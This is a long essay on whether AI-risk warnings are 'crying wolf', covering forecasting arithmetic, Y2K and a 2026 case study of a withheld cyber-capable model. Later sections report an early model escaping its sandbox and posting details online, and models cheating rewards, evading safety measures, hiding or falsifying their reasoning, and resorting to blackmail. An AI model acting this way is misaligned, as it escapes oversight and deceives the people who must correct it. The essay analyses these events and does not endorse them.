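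Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) pressed this complaint that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize. Critics had told them that the company's work would destroy the world. Matthew Barnett had planned to join the protest against Meta in 2023, so he had not always dismissed such fears. The three complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text for them to answer. A reader objected that it was unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had addressed this demand long before. Theory can justify some concern about a danger nobody has seen, but it is much less useful for deciding when the danger will come or how far to trust the people predicting it.

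Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that it would be fair to say the AI safety community had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not emerged within ten years at most, which means a deadline of January 2035. She thought superintelligence was more likely than not by then.

Few advocates have given their critics such a clear date. But the test would be hard to apply, because people may disagree about whether an AI could disempower humanity unless it does so. It is also unfair to advocates who put the chance at one in ten or only wanted better testing, since they would not have made a failed prediction if no such AI existed in 2035. She made this distinction earlier in the essay but did not apply it when she set the deadline.

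She advised advocates to emphasise their uncertainty and to present strict proposals as precautions against something that might happen. One reader replied that nobody gets urgent political action with such careful language, and that overconfidence damages credibility mainly with technical experts. Another put the chance of doom at about 90% and was willing to look foolish in the other 10%.

Finally, she suggested, less firmly, that advocates should spend less effort forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive and more on plans that would work if it came soon. The plans would be useful whatever the date. But she suggested this partly because fewer and vaguer forecasts would expose advocates to fewer accusations of crying wolf, and such forecasts would also make it harder for the public to tell whether the advocates had been right.

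## How much an unfulfilled warning should count against its author

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse defended AI safety advocates partly by showing how few failed predictions their critics could produce. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future, thinks this kind of defence concedes too much. Several people had asked her whether advocates cried wolf about an early GPT model, and she was tempted to reply that she knew of nobody who had. But she came to think that such a denial accepts the premise that it is shameful to raise even one alarm over something that turns out fine. She thinks a good lookout raises many alarms that come to nothing.

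### The cost of running up the hill

Grace's argument rests on simple arithmetic. Let C be what the villagers lose by responding to an alarm, L the damage done by a wolf that meets no resistance, and p the chance of a wolf. If the villagers stay at home, they lose p × L on average. If they respond, they lose C whether or not there is a wolf, assuming they always save the sheep. They should therefore respond whenever p × L is greater than C, which means whenever p is greater than C/L.

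If the damage is 100 times the cost of responding, this threshold is 1%. At a 1% chance, 100 alarms will on average include one wolf attack and 99 false alarms. Responding to all 100 costs 100 × C, and stopping the one attack saves the same amount. The village therefore breaks even at 99 false alarms per real attack and comes out ahead if there are fewer.

The figure of 99 is an average, so a run of false alarms can easily be longer. When each alarm has a 1% chance of being real, there is a 37% chance that the first 99 are all false.

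Grace worries that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they expect only one chance to raise the alarm. But she also sees a danger that someone could excuse any number of unfulfilled warnings by saying that none was ever likely to come true.

The pause letter asked AI labs to give up far more than OpenAI did by delaying GPT-2, so the rule also means that the letter was worth following only if the potential harm was more likely or much worse.

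### Villagers with less to lose

One reader of Grace's essay replied that the shepherd and his neighbours have different things at stake. A lost flock may be 100 times as bad as a wasted trip for the shepherd, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours, so they should respond only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If experience shows that one alarm in 20 is real, the shepherd still wants them to come, but they are right to stay home, so nobody answers the next alarm even if there is a wolf.

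This is a good objection because it explains how people can ignore warnings without being foolish. Another commenter, on a similar story, imagined villagers who answer the alarm so often that they harvest only half their crop and some of them starve. A lookout who is an expert on wolves may know very little about food, and researchers who understand how AI could go wrong may likewise be poor judges of what medicine or education would lose from a pause.

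In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, a study of weather warnings, Roulston and Smith (2004) estimate the costs in the fable. Each alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 each, and the three sheep at risk are worth $200 each, or $600 in total. Since an alarm costs a tenth of what the sheep are worth, the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false. The villagers in the story stop responding after two or three. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

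They then worked out what a forecaster should do if people heed fewer warnings when more of them are false. In the simplest version of their model, the boy's estimates of the danger are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. He shouts whenever his estimate passes a threshold t, and the share of villagers who respond is also t. He then warns of a share 1 − t² of all attacks. If responding is almost no burden, the village avoids a share t × (1 − t²) of its losses.

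With a threshold of 10%, the boy warns of 99% of attacks, but only a tenth of the villagers respond, so the village avoids about 10% of its losses. At the best threshold, 1/√3 or about 58%, the boy misses a third of the attacks, but enough villagers respond to avoid about 38% of the losses. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

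The model gives some support to advocates who save their alarms for the clearest dangers, though less than it first seems to. Roulston and Smith also modeled a public less intolerant of false alarms, with a loss 100 times the cost of responding. The best warning threshold in that case was about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cut the village's total costs by more than half. But when confident forecasts were rare and the public was very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because such a public responds only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can seldom give. Someone warning about an AI catastrophe is closer to this second case. The results also depend on an assumed link between false alarms and compliance, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that nobody understood the real link well.

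A forecaster who says only "take cover" has to guess how much trouble a response would be for each listener and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Publishing probabilities avoids this problem. If the boy says there is a 5% chance of a wolf, the shepherd can come and his neighbours can stay at home, and all of them have used the forecast sensibly. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) provides some evidence that this helps. In a laboratory game where protection was expensive, students bought it 88% of the time when they saw a probability that justified it, but only 62% when they received the advice alone.

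In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short story on the Effective Altruism Forum, the boy states his probability each time, but the villagers still call him an alarmist. Nobody comes at the third alarm, and the wolf eats them all. A commenter pointed out that saying "there's a 5% chance of a wolf" is different from shouting "wolf!" whenever the chance passes 5%. People ignore the second kind of warning, as they ignore car alarms, because it is usually a false alarm.

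### What a quiet outcome does to trust

The cost-loss rule helps judge whether an alarm was worth raising. A listener also has to decide how far to trust the person who raised it. A false alarm always counts against that person, but how much depends on what they said.

Suppose that a warner puts the chance of some harm at w and a sceptic puts it at s. A listener who cannot tell which of them understands the danger better starts with even odds between them. If the harm does not occur, the listener should compare the chances that each gave to that outcome. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the odds in favour of the warner are multiplied by

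(1 − w) / (1 − s).

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, a warner puts it at 5%, and a listener initially trusts both estimates equally. If no harm occurs, the odds favouring the warner's estimate over the sceptic's fall from 1 to about 0.95, because the warner gave that outcome a 95% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%. The listener's trust in the warner's estimate falls from 50% to about 49%. The table repeats the calculation for bolder warnings.

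| Warner's stated chance of harm | Trust after one quiet outcome | Trust after three independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 46% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |

One failed warning given at 90% probability damages its author's credibility as much as about 46 failed warnings given at 5%. Critics who treat every unfulfilled warning as a broken promise are in effect assuming that everyone who gave a warning was close to certain. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction by 2036 at more than 10%. If it hasn't happened by then, someone who had been undecided between a 10% estimate and the sceptic's 0.1% should still be almost undecided.

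This is less comforting for warners than it sounds. A reader of the parable asked how the boy knew that the chance was 5% and not 0.001%. Quiet nights are weak evidence either way, since both estimates make them likely. They barely change trust in a modest warner, which may start far below 50% for a stranger with no record. A single wolf would be much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by w/s, or 50 in the first example, and raising trust in the warner from 50% to 98%.

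The last column of the table assumes that the outcomes are independent. But three AI models may be so alike that either all of them are dangerous or none is. Three harmless releases would then count as one test, and trust in the 5% warner would stay at 49%. Kevin Roose's complaint relied on the number of systems released without disaster, but that number matters only if somebody thought each system had a real and separate chance of causing one.

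### Warnings without numbers or dates

We can do this arithmetic only if the warner gave a probability and a period. OpenAI gave no probabilities in 2019, the pause letter contained none, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has refused to say when he expects a catastrophe. Listeners have to guess what such people meant. A critic can guess 90% and a defender 5%, so the same quiet outcome either ruins the warner's reputation or barely affects it, and nothing the warner said shows which guess is right. A missing date causes a similar problem, because someone who is 90% sure of eventual disaster may have given it only a 1% chance of happening in the year that just ended.

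One reader of Grace's essay thought that warners who want to be believed should make predictions that are hard to prove wrong, for instance by giving no timetable. Another replied that listeners would regard such a person as a useless predictor from the start. Listeners should do so, because vagueness is a fault even in a sincere warning. It protects the warner from blame but leaves the public unable to judge whether a precaution is worth taking, or to learn from what happens next. Sceptics who say only that everything will be fine are also too vague.

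People who can't say when a catastrophe will happen could still say what they expect to see before it. Another reader of the parable asked whether a 15% chance of big grey wolves tonight should mean dead sheep by noon. Barnett and colleagues similarly ask Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for predictions about systems earlier and weaker than a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

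In an online appendix to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on programming tasks. They say one would expect such behavior if AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. Without a prediction written down beforehand, each side can claim the same cases as support for its view.

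### Disasters that people prevented

A warning can also go unfulfilled because people took precautions. The warner should then be judged by the chance of harm they expected with those precautions in place. Someone who expected a 90% chance of serious computer failures without repairs, and 5% with them, loses almost no credibility when the repaired computers run smoothly. But a warner can credit the precautions whenever the harm does not occur, so that claim has to be checked against what happened to people who took none.

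The standard case is Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing for it at around $300 billion. The economist Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, gives a figure as high as $500 billion and argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem. A British business group told travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year, but nothing much happened there or in Eastern Europe.

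Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, because many systems work with dates in the following year. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so the best forecast for 2000 was that none would. He concludes that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Quiggin was defending his own record as one of the few sceptical commentators in the Australian press, but he had risked being wrong by stating his view before the date. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson took the same risk. In *The Millennium Bug*, from December 1999, he used a study of his university's systems to give reasons not to panic, and complained that few experts would predict the outcome (Anderson, 1999).

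Defenders of the Y2K repairs dispute the comparison between countries. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that large companies in Italy and Spain acted even where their governments were less visible, and that the countries that started first helped the others. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* calls the widely repeated claim that Italy spent only £1.6 million misleading, because the figure covered only the running costs of co-ordinating the work. A US Senate committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted". The committee's chairman, Bob Bennett, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to mention their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

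Quiggin quotes a report by an American presidential council, which cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies had experienced Y2K faults before the new year, almost all unknown to the public. This shows that the bug was real, but it also supports Quiggin's argument, since the companies had mostly repaired the faults before anyone was inconvenienced. The repairs probably did prevent many failures in large organisations. But countries that did far less also avoided collapse, so it is hard to believe that the repairs prevented one elsewhere.

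The GPT-2 warning is only weakly defended by the claim that it prevented the harm it predicted. Anyone could download a replica or the original by the end of 2019, and large-scale misuse still did not follow, so OpenAI's caution cannot be the main reason it didn't happen. The publicity may have made people a little more wary of machine-written text, but nobody has measured that. The defence does not apply at all to the pause letter or the warnings about Llama 2, since no laboratory paused in response to the letter and Meta published the model's weights.

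### Scored track records

Grace proposes collecting detailed records of what a person or movement has predicted and scoring them well. One good statistical tool for this is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a warning at 5% scores 0.0025 and one at 90% scores 0.81. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Another measure, the logarithmic score, depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The difference between two people's logarithmic scores gives the same result as the formula for updating trust.

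Scores are fair only if they cover every forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used 10,000 simulated outcomes to compare an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. The extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large over all the outcomes, but the extremist did better on the most extreme 5%. Anyone who checks forecasts only after a catastrophe will therefore rate the extremist above the better forecaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because nobody examines their forecasts when no catastrophe has happened.

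People who accuse a forecaster of crying wolf make the opposite mistake. They look only at quiet periods, when someone who never warns always has the better record. Forecasters can suffer from both mistakes. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. They were acquitted on appeal.

The main difficulty with AI is that there are few forecasts to score. Getting more would mean persuading advocates and sceptics to give numbers and agree on what would count as the harm, and then waiting. Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to test over short periods, and a forecast of extinction could never be confirmed because nobody would survive to score it.

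The largest test of such forecasts so far was a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" with proven records answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on the first 38 questions to have known answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A sceptic who predicts every year that nothing will happen has the same advantage.

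AI progressed much faster than either group expected. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of extinction, so the institute could not use the record to judge which of those views to trust.

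A good record of predicting AI's progress is limited evidence that someone's warnings about its dangers are right. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he dismissed worries about AI as speculation when he was a journalist in 2015. He now trusts the people who held them much more, because they foresaw how important AI would become and some have since made very accurate short-term forecasts. His employer funds work on AI risk, which could bias him, but few people enjoy admitting publicly that they were wrong, and the record he describes deserves some credit. But it is mostly a record of predicting what AI would be able to do. Someone can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will be dangerous, and Matthews notes that the people he admires disagree with one another about the dangers.

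The tournament's next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

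## Claude Mythos and the return of the GPT-2 comparison in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it generally because it feared people would use such a model to break into computers. Three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019, so anyone who had concluded from GPT-2 that such warnings are empty had to decide whether to believe another from some of the same people.

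### Project Glasswing

Mythos was a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let intruders in, and at writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

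Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could repair the flaws. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other groups that look after important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It said it wanted everyone to have models of this class eventually, once safeguards could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Like OpenAI in 2019, it had announced a conditional delay, so a later release would not by itself contradict the warning.

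Anthropic's evidence was much better than OpenAI's had been in 2019. OpenAI had published samples of GPT-2's writing and a list of things people might do with it. Anthropic described specific flaws that outsiders could look up. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. For flaws that nobody had repaired yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known in April.

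Anthropic also compared Mythos with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 took control of one.

The table compares the two warnings on the five questions that decide whether a warning deserves to be called crying wolf.

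| Question | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Misleading news, impersonation, fake posts, spam and phishing | More frequent and more destructive cyberattacks |
| How likely? | No figure | No figure for attacks, but confidence that similar models would soon exist elsewhere |
| By when? | No date | No date for attacks, "not be long" for similar models |
| What action? | Time to discuss the risks, and government monitoring | Time to repair software, and faster repairs throughout the industry |
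| What happened? | Little misuse of GPT-2 itself, and much more with later technology | Outsiders confirmed most of the flaws they checked. AI-assisted attacks rose from September, mostly by known methods |

Anthropic's warning was no more precise than OpenAI's about how likely the harm was or when it would come. Its forecast about other developers was easier to check and proved largely accurate. In October Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits, although the security firm Irregular still found it behind the leading closed models. The rise in attacks is weaker support for the warning, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the weaknesses involved were not new, whereas Anthropic was most worried about a model that could find unknown ones.

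### Checks by outsiders

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the testers had told Mythos to attack and given it a way into the network. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems without help, but said it did not know how the model would do against well-defended ones.

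The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026), in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called Anthropic's decision "evidence of seriousness" but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. If a model produces thousands of mistaken reports along with the real ones, skilled people still have to sort them, which makes the model less useful to an attacker. They also objected that one company was deciding whose systems got protection first. Anthropic's partners mostly make popular software, and an attacker who knew a lot about hospital equipment or power stations might use such a model on systems that none of the partners understood.

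Anthropic answered part of this on 22 May in its first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos rated as serious. About nine in ten were real, but about six in ten were as serious as Mythos had rated them. Anthropic also reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had with Opus 4.6.

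Other sceptics doubted that Mythos added much to what people could already do. Schneier noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Withholding a model achieves little if models that anyone can use are just as good. But Aisle had given its models selected pieces of code, and finding a flaw in those is far easier than searching an entire operating system for one.

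The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument the day after the announcement, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He thought open models could do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He also noted that Anthropic had tested it with sandboxing turned off. Sandboxing is meant to stop an intruder who gets into a browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Its absence is a good reason to treat the Firefox figures as a comparison between models and not as a forecast of real break-ins. But it does not rule out the danger, because Anthropic also described an exploit in which Mythos combined four vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandboxes.

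In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport compared scores on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport called "solid incremental progress" and not a nightmarish leap. But Mythos failed about half as often as Opus 4.6, and the difference in writing exploits was much larger. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to what commentators inferred from Mythos, arguing that people with better tools for finding flaws should become better at containing new AI models, not worse. That may be true in the long run, but only after somebody has repaired the flaws.

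### The guarded release and the American order

Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted users, but has different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this would sometimes catch legitimate work. It still warned in its release post, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, that without safeguards people could misuse the model "to cause serious damage".

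According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic manager Dianne Penn told Nolan that the company had released the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Only 18 days earlier, in the May update, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release.

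Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. This argument about marginal risk resembled those sceptics had made about Mythos in April.

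*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

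### "Scare, hype, release"

The release gave critics their best opportunity to repeat the accusation. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that Anthropic had called the model too dangerous and held hushed meetings in Washington, and that its valuation had jumped. Two months later, he wrote, the world had not ended, customers were starting to limit their spending on AI, and Anthropic had added some guardrails and put the model on sale. He pointed out that Clark and both Amodeis had worked on the GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of repeating the same tactic for seven years: "scare, hype (evoking media interest), and (eventually) release". He thought journalists had fallen for it again.

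The authors do overlap, and Anthropic did have a commercial motive. It was about to ask investors for money, and a warning that its product was powerful enough to threaten every operating system also advertised that product. The suspicion that the warning was commercially motivated gets some support from the speed of the change in June, and from outsiders' inability to judge when the safeguards were good enough.

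But an honest developer that withholds a model until it has safeguards will also raise an alarm, attract attention and later release the model, which is the pattern Marcus describes. The two releases also differed, since OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's full weights with no protection, while Anthropic kept the weights and gave the public a version that refuses or redirects the requests it had worried about. The absence of a wave of attacks using Mythos before June is very little evidence for either side, because only selected organisations had the model then and both Anthropic and its critics would have expected none.

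Two episodes in seven years are also weak evidence of a routine. The Decoder notes that after GPT-2 the industry mostly stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and released them. Anthropic had released many models that way.

Ben Thompson, a business analyst, partly agreed with the critics in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. He sympathized with people who call Anthropic's statements scaremongering for marketing. He asked why a company that feared Mythos would release Fable and then fight a government restricting it. But he had found Fable extremely impressive, and could accept that Mythos was better at finding and exploiting flaws and that "Anthropic's cautious roll-out was justified".

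Thompson thought that Anthropic sincerely believed its safety arguments and that they kept turning out to be good for business. With Fable, for example, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, which it said would help it catch jailbreaks. Thompson suspected that the company would one day find a safety reason to train on that data. At launch, Anthropic had also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping people build rival models, though it soon agreed to tell users when this happened. Thompson feared a company convinced of its own good intentions more than he would a cynical one. This is a better criticism than the charge of lying because it does not depend on anyone's secret motives, and it leaves open whether the danger was real.

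### The quotation that Amodei never gave

In June 2026 many people repeated a stronger version of the comparison, claiming that Dario Amodei is on record calling GPT-2 too dangerous to release. They were referring to OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which he helped write, but the phrase came from news headlines and is not in the announcement.

Marcus calls the announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", which a reader could easily mistake for its title and then quote as the words of one of its authors. Critics can fairly hold Amodei responsible for his part in withholding a model that then did little harm, but it isn't fair to quote him as having been sure the model would cause harm.

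The April announcement of Mythos also does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though the headlines were closer to the text this time. Anthropic wrote that such abilities make AI models "dangerous in the wrong hands", and in May it said it was not releasing the model because it lacked adequate safeguards.

### The case that caution was warranted

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed with the cynics that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but he thought the caution was probably justified. He checked Anthropic's account of the OpenBSD flaw by finding the March 2026 repair in the project's public records, in code about 27 years old. He considered a delay that gave trusted teams extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

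Willison also quoted people who maintain widely used free software and had no stake in Anthropic's announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been so poor a few months earlier that they were funny, but then "the world switched" and the reports became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, said he was spending hours a day on these reports.

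Both men made these remarks before the Mythos announcement and were talking about AI reports in general. The remarks are therefore strong evidence that the danger was not invented for publicity, but weaker evidence for withholding one model. If other models were already producing so many good reports, attackers could use those models to find flaws too. The maintainers' experience mainly supports the other half of Anthropic's plan, which was to get software fixed quickly.

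Amodei defended the delay on 21 October in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

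Holding Mythos back probably did cost Anthropic money. Its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months or so to early April, according to figures quoted in *Against Credulous AI Hype*, so a few months without its best product could have been expensive. But a four-month gap between having a model and selling it is weak evidence of restraint by itself. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, and GPT-4 is not generally remembered as a withheld model. Anthropic also planned to charge its partners for Mythos once their free credits ran out. Still, Amodei's account makes it less likely that the episode was a stunt, because a company that wanted only attention could have released the model in April, when interest in it was highest.

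### The British network tests from April to December

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos again in May, using a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed to finish that simulation.

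The institute also had to keep revising its estimate of how fast AI was improving at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over a year, the first rate means nearly a threefold increase and the second nearly a sixfold one. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster estimate, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

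By the end of the year the early tests were too easy. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The testers had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted any way to break in, so the two OpenAI models had to do original security research. They compromised the network without help in every run they completed, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were still no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.

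These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the trend in April. The institute has no model to sell, and within eight months a competitor's models had gone well beyond what Mythos Preview could do in its first test. As with GPT-2, later models turned out to be more dangerous than the one a company had withheld. But GPT-2's ability to do harm was mostly a guess in 2019, while testers had watched Mythos take over a network in the month it was announced. None of the tests measures how often real attackers succeed against companies that defend themselves.

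### Staff doubts in November

The next warning came from employees. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release the strongest internal models. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

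These employees worried that nobody could control the new models at all, whereas Anthropic had feared in April that hackers would use Mythos. Models that learn by earning rewards were getting better at cheating to raise their scores, sometimes by getting past safety measures. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write down before they answer, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version.

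Some evidence of this kind was already public. The Decoder reports that an early version of Mythos broke out of a sandbox during internal use, reached the internet and posted details of how it did so on public websites. Anthropic found such behaviour less often in the finished Mythos Preview than in its earlier models, but thought the consequences could be worse because the model was more capable.

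In response to the employees' concern, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

This report is unlikely to be one more advertisement for the companies' secret models, as critics might suspect, because several of the employees complained that their executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared that the executives would choose profits over safety. But the sources are anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Outsiders also can't try to reproduce what the employees described, whereas Willison and the British institute could do so with Anthropic's findings in the spring. In that respect the November warning is closer to the one about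 GPT-2, and the public has to take much of it on trust.

### Who acted on the Mythos warning

There is little sign that the memory of GPT-2 led the people who mattered most to ignore Anthropic's warning in April. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to make sure they were preparing for attacks with Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. He added that the bankers were already in town, so the meeting was less urgent than Bloomberg's headline suggests, but two of the country's most senior financial officials still took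 the warning seriously.

About 50 organisations were soon using Mythos to examine their software, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join them. That month the American government restricted even the version with safeguards, which was further than Anthropic wanted it to go.

Most of these organisations could check the warning by running the model or asking experts who had. Ordinary readers could not, and some of them compared Mythos to GPT-2. One commenter under Schneier's essay accepted that Mythos was an advance but called the talk of danger "pure marketing hype", like OpenAI's claim about GPT-2. A single comment doesn't show how common this reaction was. It is also unclear whether GPT-2 causes such doubts. Marcus's three objections in April were technical, and he made the comparison with GPT-2 after Fable came out. He also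 showed concern about the danger in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, where he called Anthropic's consortium "likely a good thing" and argued that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

Nobody has measured whether officials or companies would have done more if the GPT-2 episode had never happened. The response fell short in places that spring, and the known reason was a shortage of people. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow the pace of reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

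## Whether false alarms have cost AI risk advocates credibility

In December 2024, Kevin Roose complained that people were starting to discount AI safety advocates' predictions. He was describing a false-alarm effect, which researchers have studied since at least the 1980s, mostly with warnings about storms and other natural hazards, and with conflicting results.

### Tornadoes and icy roads

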